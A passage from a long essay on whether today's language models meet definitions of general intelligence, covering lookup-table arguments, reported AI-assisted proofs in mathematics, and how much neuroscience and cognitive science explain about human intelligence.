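A smaller table would have to rely on luck. By Shieber's calculation, a table that can handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling at least three-quarters of 100 lines chosen at random. With 1,000 lines, the chance falls to about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

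The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is enough for a complete table of conversations about 44 characters long, or roughly nine words. In longer conversations, the model isn't looking up its replies in a complete table.

Block knew about the problem of size but didn't think it mattered, because he was attacking the view that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. For that claim, it matters a great deal that the simplest way to fake the behaviour is physically impossible.

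But the strength of the evidence depends on the questions. Shieber's calculation assumes an interrogator who might ask anything. Block suggested that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people with ordinary judges, and five minutes of small talk would do little to expose it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, made a better objection to the fourth step. When we infer that a stranger is intelligent, we already know that the stranger has a human brain and isn't reading the answers from a phone. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery, but it wouldn't be if we knew people had worked hard to make convincing fakes. So it isn't mere prejudice to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. Maudlin also holds that no output could be enough by itself. The lookup table establishes this only as a point of logic,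 and he assumes what he needs to prove when he says that language models are a real example of unintelligent systems with good outputs.

In a letter in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to the same step for a different reason. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes when only the human mind is one. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He says this principle is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence, so evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

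No machine could pass that test, because the mechanism of a working machine always accounts for its behaviour. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent either. "Token prediction" also describes what the network learns to do, but not how it does it. Leon Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

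Block's position is more careful than Vannacci's. He thought that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent, and that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. He thought the lookup table lacks intelligence because it only replays other people's answers. Anyone who uses his argument against language models has to show that the models do the same.

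### Mathematics since the February argument

By the time Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote, language models had solved some open problems in mathematics, including a few of the many that Paul Erdős left behind. They argued that these proofs mainly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed unsolved only because they were obscure. They also objected that developers train models on benchmarks or very similar material, but that objection can't apply to open problems, because nobody can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist yet.

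The charge of obscurity had already weakened by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that a grid-like arrangement of points came close to maximising the number of pairs exactly one unit apart. A month before the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had included the problem in his ten favourites to counter the impression that Erdős's questions were all trivial. The model found a better arrangement using decades-old tools from algebraic number theory. The mathematicians who studied the proof had thought it far-fetched to use those tools on this problem. Nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and explained the proof.

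In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge formulated in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. The proof holds in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle can sweep through while pointing in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved Kakeya in three dimensions the year before. The mathematician Nets Katz called the three-dimensional proof a "once-in-a-century kind of result" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

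People posed these problems and proved the first cases, including local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. The models generated the general proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof with its checker the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes.

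The human contribution was larger here. Alpöge had prepared for this problem for years. In his announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right place to try them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts, was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

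Anthropic says an earlier request for Claude to attempt the hypothesis led to a new result on the same subject but no proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that outsiders can't divide the credit exactly, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz calling the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

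AI has now proved more than minor theorems. It is harder to say whether these proofs are recombination, but the answer matters less than it did in February. The unit distance result fits that description, and so, in a way, does a proof that combines two existing ideas. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If finding new connections is recombination, a lot of the best human mathematics is recombination too. These proofs also weren't replays in Block's sense, since no programmer or earlier mathematician had written them down.

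The proofs therefore strengthen the fifth step of Chen and colleagues' argument, and in mathematics they reach into the third tier, at least for a model guided by an expert. They give much less support to the claim that today's systems are general. A proof has a fixed goal and its correctness can be checked, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. No program can certify that a news source is trustworthy or that a plan for closing a school is fair. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

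Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was uneven in a way that a person's would not be. A mathematician who had found such a proof could normally explain it to colleagues, but when Alpöge asked Claude to write the proof up in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty" of slop.

Two other criticisms from Quattrociocchi and colleagues still partly hold. They said that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes, and Alpöge did choose the problem and the approach. They also said that models are brittle in unfamiliar conditions. The best models' results on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence against this than any mathematical proof, but only for games with fixed rules and definite goals.

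### Which definitions today's systems meet

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. He describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He also objects that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something closer to superintelligence. His first point is a good reason to distrust a single verdict, but we can still check whether a system meets a particular definition.

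Quattrociocchi and colleagues would prefer to return to what they regard as the original definition, which is robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. But early definitions varied. Voss's was similar to this one, while Gubrud's was about work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's formula in support, although it scores only behaviour and they distrust definitions of that kind.

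| Definition | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 1 (Emerging AGI) | Met | They already gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Met, if one accepts their exclusions | Expert-level results in many fields; they don't require fast learning, independent goals or a body |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 (Competent AGI) | Undecided | No agreed list of tasks or pass mark |
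| Burnell and colleagues | Undecided | No published profile of a real system |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Undecided | Strong results on unfamiliar games and open problems, weaker evidence where goals are vague |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met when last measured | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Not met | Models still need far more data than people to learn many things, such as a first language |
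| OpenAI's charter | Not met if physical work counts, otherwise undecided | Nobody has shown that AI outperforms people at most paid work |

Economic data can't yet settle the question in the last row. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and a small effect could equally mean that the systems aren't capable or that firms are slow to adopt capable ones.

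If a model proved another famous theorem, not much in this table would change. A more useful test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for several weeks, with vague instructions and no help from its developers, and compare its work with a new employee's. Most people can learn a job that way, and none of the evidence that Chen and colleagues rely on tests whether a language model can.

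## What neuroscience and cognitive science explain, and what they do not

Most people can learn an unfamiliar job within weeks, but nobody can explain in any detail how their brains do it. Neuroscientists have mapped and recorded a lot of brain tissue, and psychologists can predict many human choices. How much of human intelligence this work explains depends on what counts as an explanation.

### What an explanation would have to cover

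The vision scientist David Marr proposed that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level what procedure it uses, and the implementational level what physical parts carry out the procedure. Neuroscience ultimately wants to understand the brain at all of these levels, as Jonas and Kording (2017) write in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

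A person and a pocket calculator that both multiply 347 by 26 solve the same problem with different procedures and different hardware. Understanding the problem, the procedure or the hardware doesn't automatically explain the other two. An engineer could trace every wire in the calculator without noticing that it multiplies, and a shopkeeper can use it to multiply without knowing how it works.

Researchers disagree about intelligence even at the computational level, which describes what an intelligent system achieves. Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's give competing descriptions, and neither gives a procedure that a brain could follow.

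Predicting what a system will do is different from explaining it, though a good theory can do both. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. The equations predict the shape of the spike and explain it by the movement of sodium, which rushes into the cell, and potassium, which flows out more slowly. Anyone who understands this can work out that a poison that blocks sodium channels will stop the spike. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but gives people no theory of folding to reason with.

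### A worm with 302 neurons

The adult hermaphrodite of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, after about 15 years of work, much of it tracing cells by hand on printed micrographs. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does, which includes finding food, sleeping and learning to avoid harmful smells.

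A connectome leaves out a lot, often including whether a connection excites or inhibits its target and how strongly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's connectome predicts the signals between its neurons. In 113 worms, they activated neurons in the head one at a time with light and watched which other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable signal in 1,310 of them. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. The simulated responses fitted so badly that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

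Part of the problem is that neurons also signal without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through fluid to other cells. The worm has more than 300 of these, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of the network they form. Randi and colleagues found that signals followed the wiring diagram somewhat more closely in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally.

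According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has recorded the activity of even 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Because each experiment captures only some of the neurons, *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) assumes that neurons are independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. Modellers also lack electrical measurements of most of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm, an open project that has been building a digital worm since 2011, estimates the missing values from other species.

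Some partial models of the worm *C. elegans* have been successful. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a network of about 15 neurons that switches between crawling forwards and reversing much as a real worm does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag motion. Simulated worms can therefore now crawl, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) said they could not. That paper also used OpenWorm's missed targets as evidence that "something's missing on the algorithm side". Evidence since then points at least as much to missing measurements as to a missing algorithm.

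### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Better measurements might not be enough to explain the brain. To test this, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

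"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong. The first test was to disable one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only one game needed at the time, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

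Other methods misled in similar ways. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system do, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of each region showed rhythms like those of a brain. One analysis picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. However, none of the methods revealed that the processor works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and sending numbers to a unit that does arithmetic or logic on them.

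Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor. They also made their experiment harder than it had to be by studying the chip only as it started up games. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists do try to isolate single operations, though this is difficult in an animal. The experiment is therefore a warning about methods and doesn't show that brains are beyond understanding. It also shows that a system can be known at one of Marr's levels and not at another, since the connectome was good enough to copy the chip exactly, yet the analyses didn't reveal its procedure.

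### Wiring diagrams of flies and mice

In 2024 researchers completed the first wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain (Rivera, 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*), which has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google followed with a diagram of a male fly's central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons (*O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*) and over 300 million connections (International Business Times Australia, *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*).

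Models built on these maps can predict more than the worm models can. One, with very simple neurons and connection strengths taken from the 2024 map, predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied that model's settings, without any training, to a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and connected the resulting model to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with walls. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number and type for each neuron, it reached 18%.

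Two hand-written rules link the network to the body, so the wiring alone does not make the fly navigate. One rule sets the direction of each turn from the difference in smell between left and right. The network's main contribution to steering is a single number for how attractive the smell is. When Minnick and colleagues removed the part of the brain that produces this number and held the number constant, the fly still found every source in a test arena.

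They also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and seven passed. In one failure, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off didn't activate its muscle neuron, because real flies also have an electrical connection there that the map doesn't include. In another, 68% of the main cells in the odour-learning centre responded to any smell, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until they reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

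The largest detailed wiring map of mammalian brain tissue that also includes recordings of neural activity covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of its brain. The MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025, and it contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were connected to each other more often than expected by chance. A companion study trained an artificial neural network on such recordings, without using the wiring, and the network could predict how neurons in other mice would respond to new videos.

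SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a far larger simulation, a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, built from atlases of cell types and pathways rather than from the cubic-millimetre map. It may help researchers study how seizures spread, but its size alone doesn't explain what the activity is for. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*, and nobody has a complete wiring diagram of it.

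### What g corresponds to in the brain

If g were a single mechanism, researchers might expect to find it in the brain, and they have looked for decades. Its best-established correlate there is overall brain size. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Simon Cox and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.28 between brain volume and g in about 29,000 people from the UK Biobank health study.

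These correlations are real but weak. At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. If a person's brain volume is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their IQ is 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

Patterns of brain activity predict g somewhat better. Julien Dubois and colleagues predicted about 20% of the differences in g among 884 young adults from how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while the participants rested. The information that helped predict g was spread over much of the brain. In a well-known theory, Rex Jung and Richard Haier give a special role to a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes, but such a network would also fit process overlap theory, in which g is only a summary of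 several shared processes.

Even a measure that ranked people perfectly by g wouldn't explain how any of them solves a puzzle. Similarly, engine size helps to predict which of two cars is faster, but it doesn't explain how an engine turns fuel into motion.

### How the brain stores what it learns

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories by changing the strength of synapses. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear stimulation of one pathway in the brain. Weakening the synapses in that pathway stopped the fear response, and strengthening them again brought it back. Fruit flies also learn to avoid a smell by weakening particular synapses.

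Animals remember quantities, such as how long food takes to arrive, and use them later in calculations. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that nobody has shown how a set of synaptic strengths could hold a number that other processes can read, and he suspects that molecules inside the neuron store it. Some evidence fits his view. In ferrets, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found that a single cell in the cerebellum could learn to pause its firing after a particular delay. They stimulated the cell's input fibres directly, so the timing couldn't have come from a network earlier in the pathway.

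Tomás Ryan and colleagues also complicated the standard account. They gave mice a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses after learning, and the mice no longer showed fear where they had received a shock. But when they used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning, the fear returned. The memory had survived without the stronger synapses, perhaps in the pattern of which neurons connect to which.

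The rat experiment is strong evidence that synaptic strength matters for recalling at least some memories, but it is less clear that memories are stored only in synaptic strengths. Until this is settled, a researcher with a perfect map of a person's neural connections (a connectome) wouldn't know where to look for a specific memory, such as a telephone number.

### Finding what is relevant

Suppose you have 1,000 beliefs and hear that your sister's train is cancelled. You realise almost at once that nobody will be there to let the plumber in. You reach this conclusion by combining your beliefs that your sister has the spare key, that the plumber comes at four, and that you're at work until six. The plumber's appointment is relevant to the cancelled train only in combination with the other beliefs.

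One way to find such combinations would be to check them all. With 1,000 beliefs there are

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500 \text{ pairs}, \qquad 2^{1000} \approx 10^{301} \text{ subsets}.$$

People have far more than 1,000 beliefs, but even with 1,000, checking every pair one after another at a hundredth of a second each would take 83 minutes. A brain might check many pairs at once, but working in parallel wouldn't make it feasible to check every subset. A computer that had checked a trillion subsets a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, a negligible fraction of them.

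People don't search this way. They could instead file beliefs by topic, so that news about your sister brings up the key, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this couldn't work in general because any belief might bear on any other. A football match becomes relevant to your sister's journey if the replacement bus passes the stadium. The importance of the news also depends on everything else you believe, since the news hardly matters if the plumber has his own key. Fodor thought the mind handles some tasks, such as early vision, with modules that consult only limited information. He argued that ordinary reasoning can't work like that, so it can't use this usual way of keeping a computation manageable.

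Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought it was a mistake to picture the mind as a store of facts. If a program needs rules for deciding which facts matter, it will need further rules for deciding when those rules apply, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with a body, habits and concerns, so what matters stands out to them. This is a plausible description of what it's like to be a skilled adult, but it doesn't explain how the brain makes relevant details stand out and irrelevant ones fade into the background.

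Both arguments can make people seem better at finding what is relevant than they are. Plenty of people would not remember the plumber until half past four. A theory therefore only has to explain how people find enough of what is relevant so quickly, not how they find all of it. That is easier, but nobody has a tested account of how people do it across everyday life.

### Why theories of thought have to be tractable

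Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method that always solves it needs time that grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) describes the Tractable Cognition thesis. Human brains have limited time and resources, so no theory of thought can be right if it requires people to solve intractable problems.

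A standard example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start. A computer that checks every possible tour, at a billion tours a second, finishes instantly for 10 cities but takes about two years for 20 and about ten million years for 25. Better methods are much faster, but no known method is guaranteed to stay fast for every set of cities.

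The travelling salesman problem is trivial if the cities lie on a circle, because the best tour follows the circle. It stays fairly easy if only a few cities lie inside the circle. Van de Pol and colleagues therefore don't think researchers should reject a theory just because it is intractable. The theory may be too general and include hard cases that people never face. It is more useful to identify which feature makes those cases hard.

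The psychologist Ian Apperly worried that any of a person's beliefs might be relevant to predicting what they will do, which is Fodor's problem applied to reasoning about other people's beliefs. Many researchers suspected that the difficulty came from nesting, as in "she thinks that I think that she knows". Van de Pol and colleagues proved that this kind of reasoning is intractable in their logical model, and that limiting the nesting would not, by itself, make it tractable.

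Some theories try to avoid intractability with shortcuts. They propose that the mind weighs the benefit of more thought against the time and effort it takes, that it uses a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, or that it consists entirely of specialised modules. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) object that the origin of good shortcuts still needs explaining. The usual explanation is evolution, but they proved that finding a suitable set of shortcuts is itself intractable on all three accounts. However, their proofs apply to a process that succeeds in every possible case, while evolution had to succeed only in the environments our ancestors lived in. Evolution could therefore still have produced the shortcuts, but the proofs show that citing it isn't yet an explanation.

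This counts against particular theories, not against the view that thinking is computation. One of those theories is the classical one, in which people always choose the action with the highest expected benefit. A theory that works on a laboratory task with four options may be useless for a person choosing a career.

### Centaur and the difference between prediction and explanation

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers aimed to predict behaviour first and leave theory for later. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each choice wins. The researchers then took Llama 3.1, an open language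 model with 70 billion parameters, added new parameters equal to 0.15% of that number, and trained only the new ones. The training penalised the model only for mispredicting people's choices, not for mispredicting the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it hadn't seen, using the same penalty, −ln *p*, that developers use in pretraining. Its average penalty was 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the choice the person made a probability of 64%, compared with 57% and 56% for the others. It predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine. Its internal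 activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used the same parameter values for everyone. Centaur could adapt to each person using their earlier choices.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out a more basic limit in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them when it makes the choices itself. Suppose the better of two slot machines changes halfway through a game. A model that always predicts "the same choice as last time" will be right on most turns, because people mostly repeat themselves. But if it plays the game itself, it will never change machines, even after the other one becomes better. When Centaur played, it adapted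 only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. Unlike people, it also didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on that same task, but they compared total winnings and an estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each stage.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions given to Centaur, or replaced them with an order always to press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't understand the instructions. The false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the record of earlier turns showed that people hadn't followed it, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. Centaur's results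 when given only a list of past key presses are stronger evidence, since it still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks.

Centaur also does things no person could. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it can recall far too many digits and react faster than humans can. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the lack of a theory behind the model. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur rules out almost none, because it would probably have learned to predict that pattern too if it had been trained on invented data showing it. Centaur's extra training may also be unnecessary for a good fit to human behavior. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found that a newer ordinary language model, Llama Maverick, predicted choices on one well-known task almost as well.

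At best, Centaur describes what people do without showing the procedure they use. Helmholtz Munich, where the project's leaders work, says in *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* that Centaur combines transparent explanation with reliable prediction, but the claim about explanation isn't justified. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* points out that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation.

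But a good predictor can help people find an explanation. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting and trusting the best expert. The new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did and can be stated in one sentence. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a later paper by Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, including Binz, recommends using such models to speed up the search for hypotheses and not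 treating them as the truth about people, which seems right.

### What scientists do explain well

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that the mind is a mystery. Learning from reward is a good example of an explanation that reaches all of Marr's levels. The problem is to predict how much reward to expect. A simple procedure, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, corrects the prediction *V* after each reward *r* by a fraction *α* of the error:

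$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice, worth 1, after every flash of light, and *α* is 0.2. Its prediction starts at 0, rises to 0.2 after one drop and 0.36 after two, and reaches about 0.89 after ten. If the juice doesn't come after the next flash, the error is −0.89. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons behave like the error in a close relative of this rule. They fire strongly at unexpected juice, hardly react to fully expected juice, and go quiet when expected juice doesn't arrive. The account is incomplete, since dopamine also affects movement, and some researchers think a different learning rule fits newer experiments better.

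Early vision is another success. Researchers know what many cells in the eye and the first visual area of the cortex respond to, such as edges at a particular angle, and have a good idea of the wiring responsible. They also have a computational explanation for these responses. A program that learns to describe natural photographs using as few active units as possible develops edge detectors much like those in the cortex.

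Henry Molaison's case showed that forming new memories of events depends on brain structures that surgeons had removed, while learning a skill such as drawing while looking in a mirror does not. The time people spend reading a word rises steadily with the penalty a language model would receive for it, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. This suggests that readers also constantly predict the next word.

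Some neuroscientists think that artificial neural networks already provide a partial theory of the brain. They argue that it's hopeless to look for a short description of what every neuron does. They think it would be better to explain the brain as one can explain an artificial network, by stating the goal its circuits learn to achieve, the learning rule they use, and the architecture they start with. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks to name objects in photographs, and found that the best one predicted about half of the variation in how neurons high up in a monkey's visual system responded to pictures. They hadn't fitted the network itself to brain data, but they did have to fit a mapping from its units to the neurons.

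Networks also bear on the relevance problem. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, compares each fragment of a text with every earlier one. For 1,000 fragments that makes 499,500 pairs, the same number as before, and it repeats this over many layers without listing subsets. Transformers often pick up what matters in a long document. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Fodor's argument, that no ordinary computation could identify what is relevant, though it isn't evidence that people do it in the same way.

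The objection to treating neural networks as theories of the brain is that they can match people's answers without working the way the brain does. When researchers pasted an elephant's skin texture onto the outline of a cat, people saw a cat, while standard image networks usually classified it as an elephant. A network that accurately predicts neurons' responses to ordinary photographs may therefore be using different features from the brain. Network models partly explain why the visual system is organised as it is, but they explain much less about reasoning, for which there are few single-neuron recordings to compare them with.

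### How well scientists understand each capacity

Fodor joked that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it, and he called this the first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science. The evidence still mostly fits this law, partly because experimenters can isolate the response to a visual edge but not the choice of a career. In the table, "good" means that researchers have tested accounts at all of Marr's levels, "partial" means that at least one level is largely missing, and "poor" means that no account works beyond simplified cases.

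| Capacity | What researchers can explain | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vision | What many cells detect, how and why | Responses to complex natural scenes | Good |
| Learning from reward | The goal, a learning rule and a matching brain signal | Whether one rule covers everything dopamine does | Good |
| Recognising objects | The main stages, with networks that predict many responses | Why networks and people make different mistakes | Partial |
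| Memory | Which regions it needs and some of the changes in synapses | The physical form of a stored fact or number | Partial |
| Language | How prediction affects reading, and which regions take part | How neurons combine words into a meaning | Partial |
| Simple choices | Rules that fit many laboratory tasks | Whether the same rules apply outside the laboratory | Partial |
| Differences in g | Modest correlations with brain size and activity | What causes them | Poor |
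| Understanding other people | Models of small, artificial situations | A procedure that works with many possible beliefs | Poor |
| Finding what is relevant | Why exhaustive search is impossible | What people do instead | Poor |
| Learning a whole new job | Some of the component abilities | How the brain combines them | Poor |

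## Whether building intelligence requires understanding it

Scientists can't yet explain how people learn a whole new job or notice what is relevant. Some people conclude that nobody can build a machine that does these things either. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody understands how human intelligence works.
2. People can't replicate what they don't understand.
3. Therefore nobody can build AGI now.

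AGI here means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, however it works inside. The first premise is close to true for the abilities that matter most. The second premise can apply either to copying the brain or to matching human abilities. For copying, it means that nobody can build a machine that works the way the brain does without knowing how the brain works, which sounds almost self-evident. But a machine could be AGI without working like a brain, so the conclusion follows only if the premise also holds for matching, meaning that nobody can equal what people do without knowing how they do it.

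Pocket calculators match people at arithmetic without using human methods. Someone who believes that building intelligence requires understanding it could call this a special case, because engineers knew the right answer to every sum in advance. Other inventions are better tests of that belief.

### Inventions that came before their explanations

Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it. Variations arose by chance, and those that helped animals survive and breed became common. Understanding therefore can't be necessary for every way of producing intelligence. This offers engineers little reassurance, because evolution took more than three billion years and may have succeeded only by luck. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would still live on such a planet, so our existence doesn't show that blind search usually produces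 intelligence.

Selective breeding is much faster. Farmers in what is now Mexico turned teosinte, a wild grass with a few hard seeds, into maize thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They only had to recognise a better plant and sow its seeds. But they started with a plant that already grew and reproduced, so they didn't have to find a working design.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines in 1824. Seventeenth-century experiments had already shown that air pressure will drive a piston into a vacuum, and Newcomen's engine used this principle, making the vacuum by condensing steam. But he lacked the general theory that later engineers used to calculate the most work they could get from a given amount of heat.

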